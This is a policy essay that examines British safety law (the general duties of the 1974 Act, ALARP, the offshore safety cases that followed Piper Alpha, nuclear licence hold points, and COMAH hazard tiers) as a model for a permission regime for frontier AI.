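# British major-hazard permission regimes as a model for regulating frontier AI

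## General duties and permission regimes in British safety law

British law on safety at work has two layers. The first is the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which require every employer to protect its workers and the public from the risks of its work. Under these duties alone, an employer needs no approval before it starts, and inspectors usually step in only once something looks wrong. The second layer covers a short list of activities that could kill many people at once, including offshore oil and gas production, large chemical works and nuclear power. Operators of these activities have the same general duties, but must also satisfy a regulator that they have the risks under control. Regulators call this "permissioning", and the rules for each activity make up a permission regime. Most major-hazard regimes centre on a safety case, which is a structured argument,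 backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The question is whether Britain should copy the second layer for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and leave ordinary AI to lighter duties. As of early December 2026, the UK has no statute on frontier AI. A House of Commons committee has asked for one, but the business secretary opposes it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers and has no regulatory powers. Copying the major-hazard model would therefore be a large change, because developers would need permission where they now need none. The case for the change depends on whether permission regimes prevent accidents, whether anyone can write a sound safety case for a frontier model, where the threshold would lie, whether a regulator could do the work, and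 whether a British rule would bind developers based abroad.

### Why the 1974 Act sets goals

The Act came out of an inquiry that Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, set up in May 1970 under Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who then ran the National Coal Board. About 1,000 people a year were dying at work and half a million were being injured. In its 1972 report, the Robens committee complained that Britain had "too much law of the wrong type". The evidence, set out in *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), included nine main groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules, which five government departments and seven inspectorates administered in England alone. Parliament had mostly written these rules one at a time, each in response to an accident or scandal. A new regulation under the main factory and office statutes took five years on average to get from first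 draft to promulgation, and one took fifteen.

Only one in six of the accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act involved a breach of any specific regulation, so even perfect compliance would not have prevented most of them. The rules dealt with guards, ventilation and lighting, and did little to address training or the way managers organised the work. Robens also thought that having so many rules led the people subject to them to see safety as something inspectors imposed from outside. The inspectors, meanwhile, had too many factories to watch them all closely. A speaker in the Lords debate of January 1973, in Hansard's *Safety and health at work*, cited the Chief Inspector of Factories, who had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, or more than 300 factories each.

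The committee proposed a single Act with broad duties on whoever creates the risk, supported by regulations and codes of practice that filled in detail where it helped. The Trades Union Congress told the committee in evidence that it did not accept a general duty of care in place of specific requirements, though it later joined the employers' body in lobbying for the reforms. The historian Mike Esbester notes that some in the unions and the Labour Party thought safety at work needed strong state regulation, and rejected the idea that employers, workers and regulators shared an interest.

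The critics had some evidence. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an Australian government offshore safety official, gives the example of the 1965 British regulations on power presses. These forbade anyone to use a press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it, and observers widely credited them with a dramatic fall in accidents. Wilkinson doubts that the rules would have done as much without active inspectors enforcing them. Still, the example suggests that detailed rules work well for a familiar machine that fails in familiar ways. Robens's objection is strongest, and hard to answer, where technology changes faster than officials can write rules.

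### The duties and their enforcement

Part I of the Act contains the general duties. Section 2 requires employers to look after their employees' health, safety and welfare at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. This includes providing safe plant and systems of work, training, and supervision. Section 3 extends the protection to non-employees whom the business may affect, such as customers, contractors' staff and nearby residents. The duty concerns exposure to risk, so a prosecutor need not show that anyone was harmed. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in 1993, in a case about bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling towers.

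Section 6 puts duties on those who design, manufacture, import or supply articles for use at work. They must make the article safe by design so far as is reasonably practicable, test it, and tell users what they need to know to use it safely. If a serious risk comes to light later, they must take steps to pass on the new information. Designers and manufacturers must also carry out research to find and reduce risks. An importer is not excused because someone else designed or made the article in another country. The section does not cover risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and a buyer who promises in writing to take specified safety steps can relieve the supplier of part of the duty.

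Breach of any of these duties is a crime. Section 40 is unusual in criminal law because, once the prosecution has shown that the employer exposed people to a risk, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The Court of Appeal upheld this reversal of the burden of proof in 2002 against a challenge based on the presumption of innocence. The practical reason for the reversal is that the employer knows its own plant, its costs and the options it turned down, and the prosecutor usually does not.

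Inspectors seldom need to go to court. Under section 21, an inspector who believes that an employer is breaking the law can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for fixing the breach. Under section 22, an inspector can serve a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that carries a risk of serious personal injury. A prohibition notice requires no breach of the law and can take effect at once, and an appeal suspends it only if the tribunal directs. This power is strong, but an inspector can use it only after learning about the danger, which is usually good enough for a workplace such as a woodworking shop.

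### What "reasonably practicable" demands

The phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" qualifies nearly all of these duties, and its meaning comes from a coal-mining case older than the Act. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner's widow sued after the side of an underground roadway fell and killed him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make such roadways secure unless it could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and escapes liability only if it shows "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The Board had not shown this, and the widow won. Although *Edwards* was a civil claim for damages and the general duties of 1974 give nobody a right to sue, the courts carried the test over into the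 criminal law.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces and major hazards in Great Britain, treats "so far as is reasonably practicable" as equivalent to keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator may reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, but the courts have never said how large a disproportion counts as gross. *HID's approach to 'As Low As Reasonably Practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, a circular for inspectors in HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate, gives working figures for hazardous sites. The inspector divides the cost of a measure per death averted by the value HSE places on preventing a death, about £1 million at the time. Where the risk is already low, the operator must adopt the measure if the ratio is one or less, and perhaps if it is as high as two. Where the risk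 is close to intolerable, the operator must adopt measures with ratios up to at least ten.

Suppose that engineers at a chemical plant expect an explosion that would kill ten people once in every 1,000 years. Under the circular's criterion, that risk is exactly on the border of intolerable. The plant has 20 years left to run, so the expected number of deaths is 10 × 20 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2. A new shutdown system costing £300,000 would halve the chance of an explosion and so avert 0.1 expected deaths. That is £3 million for each death averted, three times the value placed on preventing one. The system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but British law requires the operator to buy it, and would still require it at a price of £1 million. If the same explosion were expected only once in 100,000 years, the system would avert 0.001 deaths, at £300 million each, and the operator could refuse to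 buy it.

HSE concedes in the circular that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be out by a factor of ten or more, enough to move the plant in the example a long way across the scale. Inspectors therefore start from good practice, meaning the codes, standards and industry methods that already apply to this kind of plant. An operator who follows good practice that fully covers the hazard need not do the calculation. Where good practice does not fully cover the hazard, the operator has to consider every option for reducing the risk and adopt all those that are reasonably practicable. Where the uncertainty is large, or the worst case would be very bad, HSE expects the operator to adopt any measure that looks reasonable on its face. Regulators would have to rely heavily on that last rule for a hazard with no accident record and few settled standards.

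The standard also changes over time, so an operator must keep its measures under review. A new technique can make a higher level of safety reasonably practicable, and a precaution that seemed grossly disproportionate before a disaster may not seem so afterwards.

### When Parliament adds a permission regime

In June 1974, while the new Act was still going through Parliament, an explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough killed 28 people. An expert committee then considered how to deal with such sites, and its first report, in 1976, proposed that operators should identify their sites to the authorities as major hazards, assess and control what could go wrong, and prepare for an emergency in case the controls failed. The general duties already covered assessment and control in principle, but they gave regulators no way to know in advance which sites could kill dozens of people and whether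 their operators had thought through the risks.

HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* describes the activities that need permission as those involving significant hazard, risk or public concern, such as risks of multiple deaths from one event or a linked series, or of widespread harm to health. The ALARP circular helps to explain why public concern is included. Some hazards frighten people more than their expected toll would suggest, because lay people find the danger hard to judge, some bear the risk while others benefit, or the harm may fall on later generations. HSE's examples include nuclear power, large chemical plants and the genetic modification of organisms. Government considers this wider concern when it decides what sort of regime an activity should have. An operator later considering a new safety valve counts only the people an accident might kill.

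That decision was not always easy for outsiders to understand. In 2000 the Health and Safety Commission, which set policy for HSE until the two merged in 2008, published a discussion paper on high-hazard regulation, and respondents asked for clearer reasons for imposing these regimes. The draft policy statement that followed covered existing regimes and any new ones based on safety cases, safety reports or licences, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Commission issued the final version in 2003.

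Permission regimes vary in strictness. The least strict is notification, in which the operator tells the regulator what it has on site or what it proposes to do, so that the regulator can look into it before anything goes wrong. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) grade chemical sites by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold, and the largest must also submit a safety report. Under rules introduced after the Piper Alpha platform was destroyed in 1988, an offshore operator may not run an installation until HSE has accepted its safety case. Some work is unlawful without a licence. Nuclear operators, explosives manufacturers and firms that strip asbestos all need one, so licensing is not limited to catastrophic hazards. These forms of permission can also be combined. For example, a standard condition of a nuclear licence is that the operator must have an adequate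 safety case.

### Why responsibility stays with the operator

Permission regimes require the operator to write the safety case, which addresses the worry that a company with a certificate will treat safety as the regulator's problem. Robens had made much the same complaint about detailed rules. The operator is at the plant every day and knows it better than any visiting official, so it must find the hazards, choose the controls and defend them, while the regulator challenges the result. Wilkinson notes that such a system still includes prescription, but that the operator supplies it. Once HSE accepts an offshore safety case, for example, the operator commits an offence if it departs from that case.

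HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* tells inspectors that acceptance is a professional judgement and "does not mean that the installation is safe". It means that the safety case makes a reasoned argument. The duty to "demonstrate" safety requires showing it, which is less than proving it. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) work in a similar way. Under ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023), they examine a sample of the evidence, chosen according to risk, so ONR could hardly vouch for the whole plant. This limits what the public gets from the second layer and makes the quality of the regulator's questions very important.

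The general duties still apply under a permission regime. HSE tells its inspectors to consider risks to workers under section 2 of the 1974 Act and risks to everyone else under section 3, and to check separately that the operator has reduced each as low as reasonably practicable. HSE will normally reject an offshore safety case that itself contains evidence of a more than trivial breach of the Act relevant to a major accident, unless the operator includes a plan to correct the breach. After HSE accepts a safety case, an inspector can still serve a prohibition notice on the platform, even a week later, and an operator prosecuted under section 2 or 3 still has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

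## Permission before operation: offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha, and nuclear site licences

Offshore oil and gas is a useful precedent for frontier AI because the industry had a catastrophe despite already having general duties, detailed rules and government inspectors. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, and killed 167 people. The safety case regime that followed was a response to problems that had gone unnoticed under the earlier arrangements.

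### The loss of Piper Alpha

Occidental, the American company that ran the platform, designed it to produce oil, and production began in December 1976. When Occidental asked to raise output, it got permission on condition that it also export the gas it had been burning off. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, describe gas export as an afterthought that required extensive modification. Occidental put the new gas plant beside the control room and underneath the radio room and living quarters. The original design assumed that fire was the worst possible accident, and Occidental did not properly reconsider this after adding plant that could explode.

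Treating the gas left a liquid called condensate, mostly propane, which two pumps injected into the oil pipeline, one running while the other stood by. On 6 July maintenance workers had isolated pump A to work on its motor coupling but had not begun that work. Under a separate permit they had also removed the pump's pressure relief valve and had almost certainly closed the open pipe with a metal plate, which nobody tested for leaks. At about 21.45 pump B stopped, and the operators could not restart it. They knew that the coupling work had not started, so it made sense to bring pump A back into use, but they apparently did not know that its relief valve was missing.

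Permits to work are meant to prevent this kind of mistake by recording what a maintenance team has taken apart, so that nobody switches the equipment on until the team has finished. On Piper Alpha, suspended permits went to the safety office instead of the control room. Staff there filed them by trade rather than location, so even an operator who went to check could have missed the one for the valve. The valve's position in the pipework was about 15 metres from the pump, on the floor above. Occidental's procedure required maintenance and operations staff to inspect each job and sign off the permit together. In practice, the operators were busy with their own shift handover when permits needed signing, so maintenance staff signed them and left them for the operators. The lead operators did not discuss suspended permits when shifts changed.

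Most of the physical evidence sank and none of the platform's senior managers survived, so the public inquiry relied heavily on testimony. It concluded that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate had probably escaped past the plate in half a minute. The condensate exploded at about 22.00.

The explosion wrecked the control room, cut communications and started an oil fire in the next module. Water might have cooled the structure, but Occidental switched the fire pumps to manual whenever divers were in the sea, in case the intakes sucked one in. Divers worked so often that the pumps were on manual most of the time, and smoke and flames kept the crew from reaching them. Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept producing oil into an export line shared with Piper Alpha. Some of it flowed back through a valve that seems not to have closed tightly, and fed a pool of burning oil that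 heated the gas pipelines. The first gas pipeline burst at about 22.20, initially releasing about three tonnes of gas a second, and two more had burst by 23.20. Tartan began to shut down its oil production only at about 22.40, and Claymore at about 23.00. Macleod and Richardson think that shutting down the oil earlier would probably have made a difference. Cutting off the gas almost certainly would not have, because the neighbouring platforms could not have emptied the long pipelines in time.

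The evacuation plan relied on helicopters, but smoke covered the helideck within about a minute. Nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. At least 81 people were sheltering in the main accommodation block when it slid into the sea, and all of them died. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived, mostly by climbing down ropes or jumping. The disaster killed 167 people, including two of the three-man crew of a rescue boat.

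### What rules and inspections had missed

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the inquiry and held its hearings in Aberdeen from January 1989 to February 1990 (The National Archives). The government published his report on 12 November 1990, and John Wakeham, the energy secretary, summarised it for the Commons that day (Hansard, 1990). Department of Energy officials had inspected Piper Alpha regularly and had found deficiencies, some of which led to a successful prosecution. Cullen objected that the system paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety.

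A contract rigger died on Piper Alpha in September 1987 in an accident that exposed weaknesses in permits and handovers, and a court fined Occidental for it. Ten months later the same weaknesses helped to destroy the platform. Inspectors had visited in June 1987 and June 1988, but the Oil & Gas Journal (1990) quoted Cullen's view that these inspections were superficial.

Staffing was part of the explanation. Frank Dobson, for the Labour opposition, asked Wakeham to confirm that the department had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations when the disaster happened, and that nine of the 46 jobs in its safety section were vacant. Wakeham did not address those figures, but replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980 and that the department had raised pay by 23 per cent to compete with industry for the same specialists.

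More inspectors doing the same job might have changed little, because the rules that helped them spot a corroded pipe did not require them to watch a shift handover. Macleod and Richardson argue, much as Robens had about factories in 1972, that rules enforced by inspectors encourage complacency. Prescriptive regulations still governed offshore safety in 1988, 16 years after Robens's report. A government committee under Dr J. H. Burgoyne had recommended a goal-setting approach offshore in 1980, but Dobson said Cullen had found that almost nothing had been done about it by then.

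Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The main one was that each operator should comprehensively assess its installation and present the assessment to the regulator as a safety case. The operator would then audit its own safety management, and the regulator would review those audits. New regulations that set goals would replace most of the old ones, although Cullen expected some detailed rules to remain. Wakeham said that the recommendations came from existing best practice in the industry, so the regime partly required the better companies to write down and defend what they already did. Labour and the unions called for Occidental to be prosecuted over the disaster, but it was not.

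### Separating the regulator from the promoter

Energy Voice notes that some people saw a conflict of interest in the Department of Energy overseeing both oil production and safety. The arrangement could be awkward. After the fire, the department and the Health and Safety Commission ran a joint technical investigation. The department's own director of safety, whose inspectors had been visiting the platform, led it.

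Cullen recommended a single regulator within HSE, and the government transferred the work there from the Department of Energy. Wakeham told the Commons that Cullen had found no evidence that the department had put oil before safety, and had not based his recommendation on independence. Cullen made the recommendation "on balance", with the new safety case system in mind. In 1980 the Burgoyne committee had also decided on balance, but by a majority it had chosen to leave safety with the department. Wakeham explained the change by saying that the industry had since grown more complex and the Health and Safety Commission had developed. HSE also had the advantage of already regulating large onshore plants. Barrell (1992), in a paper on the new regime, describes the recommended body as a separate HSE division that would deal only with offshore safety and employ specialist inspectors.

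Others cared more about independence. Alick Buchanan-Smith, a Conservative MP and former minister responsible for offshore safety, told the Commons that the new body should be independent and "should be seen to be independent", though he praised the integrity of the department's staff. There is a good argument for this, since a regulator that answers for production targets will face pressure whether or not it gives in. But Piper Alpha is weaker evidence for independence than people often assume, because too few skilled inspectors, looking at the wrong things, would explain the department's failure without any bias. An AI regulator could be fully separate from the ministers who promote the industry and still fail in the same way.

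### Three sets of regulations

The first safety case regulations, in 1992, put some of Cullen's principal recommendations into law (HSE 1995). Both new and existing installations needed a safety case, and operators finished putting the regime in place in November 1995, according to *U.K. offshore safety regime raises new challenges*, an article from HSE's offshore division. Operators had to resubmit their safety cases every three years. New regulations in 2005 replaced this with a review at least every five years.

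*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* now apply to most installations. They took effect on 19 July 2015 and implemented a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. They cover the territorial sea and the UK continental shelf, while the 2005 regulations still apply to inland waters such as estuaries. HSE now regulates oil and gas jointly with the Secretary of State, whose inspectors deal with serious pollution. Plans for developing an oil field go to the Oil and Gas Authority. HSE alone regulates offshore carbon storage and hydrogen.

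The regulations cover major accidents, which include any fire, explosion, loss of well control or release of a dangerous substance that kills or seriously injures someone, or has a significant potential to do so. Major structural damage with the same potential also counts, as does any other work accident that kills or seriously injures five or more people. Because potential is enough, an operator must treat a large gas leak as a major accident even if it never ignites.

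### From design notification to acceptance

The procedure begins at the design stage. Before the operator submits its plan for developing the field, it must send the regulator a design notification, early enough to change the design in response to any comments the regulator makes within three months. The regulator must either comment or say that it has no comments. It does not approve the design, but the operator must take any comments into account in the safety case. The timing matters because the legal test is whether a safety measure is reasonably practicable. Moving the living quarters away from the gas plant costs little while the platform is being designed, but it may cost so much once the platform is finished that the operator can say it is not reasonably practicable.

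The operator must send the safety case at least six months before it starts to operate a production installation, and it may not start until the regulator has accepted the case. The regulations set no deadline for the regulator's decision, and silence does not count as acceptance. The regulator can ask for more information and for changes to the case. An operator can appeal to the Secretary of State against a refusal, but the refusal stands until the appeal is over.

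For some individual operations, a company only has to notify the regulator. To drill a well, for example, it must usually give 21 days' notice, and it can go ahead unless the regulator objects. The law therefore applies the stricter form of permission to the installation as a whole and the looser one to work that happens often. The regulator can shorten most of the waiting periods.

| Step | Time limit in the 2015 regulations |
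|---|---|
| Design notification | Early enough to use comments that the regulator makes within three months |
| Safety case for a production installation | Six months before operation |
| Safety case for a mobile drilling rig or other non-production installation | Three months before the owner moves it in UK waters in order to operate it there |
| Material change to an accepted case | Three months before the change, or six weeks for a combined operation with another installation |
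| Dismantling a fixed installation | Three months before work starts |
| Well operations | 21 days' notice, or ten for some work without drilling |
| Thorough review of the case | Within five years of acceptance, then at least every five years |
| Summary of a routine review | 28 days after the review ends |
| Report that the operator has acted on a significant increase in major accident risk | 24 hours after it acts |

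### What the case has to show

A safety case must contain enough detail to show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and severity of each accident, and chosen suitable measures to control the risk. It must also show that the operator's management system is adequate to keep it within the law, that the operator manages its contractors properly, and that it has arranged audits by people sufficiently independent of the system, who may be its own employees. The last two requirements bear directly on Piper Alpha, where what people did each evening fell short of the written permit procedure.

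The numerical limits on risk come from HSE's guidance, not from the regulations. HSE treats a chance of death of about one in 1,000 a year as the most that a worker should bear. Cullen wanted every safety case to cover evacuation, rescue and a temporary refuge where people can shelter from fire and smoke while they wait to escape, because so many people on Piper Alpha had gathered in a place that could not protect them. HSE expects accidents to overcome the refuge no more often than about once in 1,000 years, and the operator must still reduce the risk below that level if it is reasonably practicable.

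Engineers use quantified risk assessment to test a design against such a limit. Suppose they expect a large gas leak in one part of a platform once in 100 years. One leak in 20 ignites, and one fire in ten burns long enough to fill the refuge with smoke. This sequence would defeat the refuge once in 20,000 years (100 × 20 × 10). If the platform has 20 sequences of this kind, together they would defeat it once in 1,000 years, which is the limit. The engineers can then look for the change that most reduces this combined frequency, such as a valve that isolates the largest leak sooner.

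The result of a risk calculation depends on its inputs. Offshore engineers have records of past leaks and fires from many similar installations, but their calculations still account for a worn seal much better than for a permit kept in the wrong office, which led to the initial leak on Piper Alpha. The law therefore requires evidence about management as well as a risk estimate, and a low estimate alone would not be enough to get a safety case accepted.

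### Independent checks and the workforce

Inspectors cannot test every valve on a platform, so the regulations require verification. The operator must list its safety-critical elements, meaning the parts whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent one or limit its effects. The definition explicitly includes computer programs. An independent, competent verifier examines these elements during design, during construction and throughout the installation's life. For a production installation, the verification scheme must be in place before the design is complete. In the 1990s, verification replaced a system in which approved bodies issued a certificate of fitness for each installation.

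The verifier, which can be a company, may not check anything it has ever been responsible for. It must also be independent enough of the managers in charge of the equipment to be objective. If it has reservations about the scheme or the list of critical elements, the operator must record them in writing, and must consider them before telling the regulator that the list is suitable. The weak point is that the operator sets up the scheme, chooses the verifier and receives its reports of failures. The regulator sees the records if it asks for them or inspects, so verification works best when the regulator is willing to read what the verifier has written.

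After the disaster the government gave offshore workers, the people most exposed to an accident, the right to elect safety committees, raise safety concerns and call in inspectors. Operators must consult the elected representatives when they prepare or revise a safety case, and must keep a copy of the current case on the installation. Under the 2015 regulations they must also tell employees and contractors how to report concerns to the regulator in confidence. Unions wanted more. Dobson asked the government to bring the industry together to reverse sackings and blacklistings, while Wakeham said that Cullen had rejected the idea that union recognition and safety were the same thing. The dispute matters because a confidential reporting line is of little use to workers who expect to lose their jobs for using it.

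### Changes, reviews and departures

A safety case can go out of date as the installation changes. An operator that plans a material change must send the regulator a revised case, normally three months ahead, and the revision does not take effect until the regulator accepts it. Moving a production platform to a new location always counts as a material change, and drilling a well never does. The regulations leave many other changes to judgement, and the operator first decides whether a change is material. The gas treatment added to Piper Alpha in 1978 would clearly have qualified, so under today's rules Occidental would have had to explain to a regulator why it was putting plant that could explode beside the control room.

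Smaller changes can add up without any one of them being material, which is one reason for the thorough review every five years. The regulator can also order a review at any time. It can direct the operator to revise the safety case, giving reasons and at least 28 days to do it. If it rejects the revision, it can suspend the safety case, and the operator must then stop operating. It can also prohibit operation if it thinks the measures in a safety case are insufficient.

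An operator commits an offence if it departs from any procedure in its accepted case that may affect health, safety or the environment. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both. The operator has a defence for emergencies if it can prove that following the case would not have been in the best interests of people's safety and that there was no time to revise it. A company that drifts away from its procedures over several months would find this defence hard to use.

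### Nuclear licences: permission in stages

Nuclear law divides permission into more steps. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, covering design, construction, training, commissioning, operation, maintenance and decommissioning. Most require the licensee to make adequate arrangements and follow them, so the company still chooses the method. ONR judges safety cases against its own assessment principles, which it has been revising during 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*.

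The licence leaves open whether each later step is safe. ONR granted a licence for Sizewell C, a planned station in Suffolk, but this did not by itself permit nuclear construction to start (ONR, 2024). Hinkley Point C in Somerset has had a licence since November 2012. ONR's *Reports related to decision to grant licence* lists separate permissions there for the first safety-related concrete in 2017, the pumping station and the unit 1 nuclear island in 2018, and later installation work.

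ONR controls these steps through hold points, stages that the licensee may not pass until ONR releases them. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) describes two ways for inspectors to set one up. The first way is to use the six "primary" powers that the licence conditions give ONR, which are to specify, approve, consent, direct, agree or notify. Disobeying a primary power is an offence. The second is to use "derived" powers, which the licensee gives ONR through the company's own procedures. These have no statutory basis and are quicker to use, and if a licensee ignores them, ONR can fall back on its primary powers. ONR uses primary powers for activities where the hazard or the stakes are greatest, and it usually advises licensees to allow three months for a permission in their plans.

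ONR controls the construction of reactors even though a half-built reactor contains no nuclear fuel. It does so because a company can rule out safer options while it builds, and then argue that changing the finished plant would cost more than the safety benefit justifies. Hold points let ONR raise its objections while changes are still cheap. An AI developer that had already spent heavily on training a model could make the same argument against changing it.

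### One hold point at Hinkley Point C

The installation of the first reactor pressure vessel at Hinkley Point C shows how a hold point works. The vessel, the steel container for the nuclear fuel, is about 13 metres long and weighs almost 500 tonnes. Its failure could have consequences too severe for the design to allow for, so the safety case has to show that the vessel will not fail. ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), named after the licence condition on construction, records each step.

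The vessel left its French factory in November 2022, after ONR had allowed the move under its lighter procedure. NNB GenCo, the EDF company that holds the licence, still had to resolve 20 points about the evidence for the vessel's quality. There were also worries about earlier quality shortfalls at the factory and irregular manufacturing records at a Japanese supplier of forgings. In July 2023 ONR specified that NNB GenCo must obtain ONR's consent before moving the vessel out of its store on the site. The lift mainly threatened workers and equipment, and ONR would probably not have used its legal powers for that alone. It used them because of the unanswered questions, and because a formal consent meant publishing its reasons.

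NNB GenCo then drew up 26 expectations that it had to meet before the work could start, ranging from evidence of the vessel's strength to security and emergency plans. A company panel examined the evidence in July and August 2024, and the company's internal regulator carried out a separate review and added three conditions. The company's nuclear safety committee discussed the hold point for 90 minutes on 25 September and supported its release. ONR sent observers to the second panel meeting and to the committee meeting.

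The formal request reached ONR in October 2024, with a list of 12 actions that NNB GenCo still had to finish. ONR's structural specialists had already assessed the 20 points and found all but six closed. None of the six affected the decision to install the vessel, but NNB GenCo had to close them before hot testing the plant. A site inspector had checked the building, the crane and the control of lifting work. The project inspector recommended consent, and planned for ONR to issue it about a week before the move, once the company had closed its remaining actions. ONR consented, and the vessel went into the reactor building that November, the first such installation in Britain for more than 30 years. ONR's head of regulation for the project said in *Major permissioning milestone reached at Hinkley Point C* (2024) that the judgement had taken months of work by a range of technical experts.

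ONR gave its consent soon after the formal request because it had done most of its work beforehand. But ONR warns its inspectors that engaging too early or too often can compromise their independence and lead a licensee to assume that ONR has accepted a draft. ONR also relied a good deal on NNB GenCo's internal checks, which makes sense when inspectors can watch those checks. This arrangement would be weaker at a company without an internal regulator or a safety committee that was willing to say no.

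Permission to repeat a step can be much easier to get. When NNB GenCo was ready to install the vessel for the second reactor, ONR used its lighter procedure and a single readiness inspection, which found no shortfalls. ONR's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026) attributes the faster approval to the confidence inspectors gained from the first installation. Relying on that confidence is reasonable for two vessels of the same design but would be harder to justify if the second differed much from the first.

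Hold points continue after a reactor starts up. At Sizewell B, the reactor next to the Sizewell C site, EDF must shut down about every 18 months for inspection and maintenance, and needs ONR's consent to restart. ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026) describes the shutdown that began on 22 May 2026. Specialists in six fields reviewed the work, including EDF's response to an unexpected alarm. As the reactor shut down, sensors had indicated a possible loose part inside one of the steam generators. EDF searched and found no loose part, no damage and no clear cause. ONR accepted EDF's argument that its existing safety case, together with extra guidance for the operators, covered a restart, and the project inspector recommended consent. ONR can give each restart this much attention because the UK has only nine operating reactors. Offshore inspectors have far more installations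 to cover and mostly return to a safety case when something changes or a review falls due.

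## Grading by hazard: the two COMAH tiers and the classes for genetically modified organisms

Britain has hundreds of chemical works, fuel depots and warehouses that hold enough dangerous material to cause a major accident. Inspectors could not follow each of them as closely as ONR follows a reactor, so the law grades hazards. COMAH sorts sites into a lower and an upper tier by the quantity of dangerous material they hold, and leaves those below the lower threshold to the general duties. The rules on genetically modified organisms grade work by how dangerous it appears after a risk assessment. If Parliament wanted a heavier tier for frontier AI, it would have to choose between these methods or combine them.

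### From Flixborough and Seveso to the 2015 regulations

The Flixborough explosion of June 1974 began when a temporary pipe, fitted to bypass a damaged reactor, gave way and released a cloud of flammable vapour. In July 1976, a runaway reaction at a chemical works near Seveso, north of Milan, spread dioxin, an unintended by-product, over the neighbouring towns. Residents waited more than a week to learn what had fallen on them, and hundreds had to leave their homes.

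The European Community responded in 1982 with a directive named after Seveso, which Britain put into effect through regulations in 1984. The regulations already had a top tier whose sites needed emergency plans, but HSE could not easily tell whether the plans existed, because the local authorities that wrote them did not have to tell HSE when they finished one. According to a written answer in Hansard (1987), HSE counted 210 top-tier sites with large inventories and 66 with small ones at the end of March that year, and knew of completed plans for 173 sites.

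The first COMAH regulations replaced the 1984 rules on 1 April 1999, following a second directive. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) replaced them on 1 June 2015, following a third directive, and still apply in Great Britain. The main changes were a new system for classifying chemicals and more information for the public.

HSE enforces the regulations jointly with the environmental regulator for England, Scotland or Wales, and ONR takes HSE's place at nuclear sites. The legal term for this partnership is the competent authority. Its remit includes environmental harm because a major accident under COMAH is an emission, fire or explosion that gets out of control and seriously endangers human health or the environment. The regulations do not cover offshore oil and gas, which has its own regime, or radiation, military sites, most pipelines and most transport by road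 and rail.

### Setting the tier by quantity

Schedule 1 to *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* lists 48 named substances or groups of substances, most with two thresholds in tonnes. A site that reaches the first is in the lower tier, and one that reaches the second is in the upper tier. These are some of the thresholds as of May 2024.

| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
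|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and natural gas | 50 | 200 |
| Methanol | 500 | 5,000 |
| Ammonium nitrate, fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Petrol, diesel and similar fuels | 2,500 | 25,000 |

Substances without their own entry in the schedule are grouped by hazard category. The most acutely toxic chemicals have lower-tier and upper-tier thresholds of 5 and 20 tonnes, while ordinary flammable liquids have thresholds of 5,000 and 50,000. A substance's own entry overrides its category. Hydrogen, for example, has a lower-tier threshold of 5 tonnes instead of the 10 that would apply to it as a flammable gas. Dioxins of the kind released at Seveso have a single threshold of one kilogram.

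COMAH grades by quantity, but officials have already judged how dangerous each substance is, so the operator only has to find the entry in the schedule and weigh the stock. If unclassified material, such as waste, could cause the same kind of accident as a listed substance, the operator must provisionally treat it as the most similar substance or category on the list.

A site's tier depends on the largest quantity of dangerous substances present, or likely to be present, at any one time. A half-empty tank does not lower the tier if the operator expects to fill it. The operator must also count any dangerous substance that it could reasonably foresee the plant generating if a process went out of control. This rule covers accidents like the one at Seveso, where the danger came from a substance that was not in storage.

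Many sites hold several substances, each just under a threshold. To deal with them, the schedule has an aggregation rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds up the fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

Each q is the quantity of a substance on site, and each Q is the threshold for that substance. If the sum using the upper-tier thresholds is 1 or more, the site is in the upper tier. The operator can do the same sum with the lower-tier thresholds to find out whether a small site is in scope.

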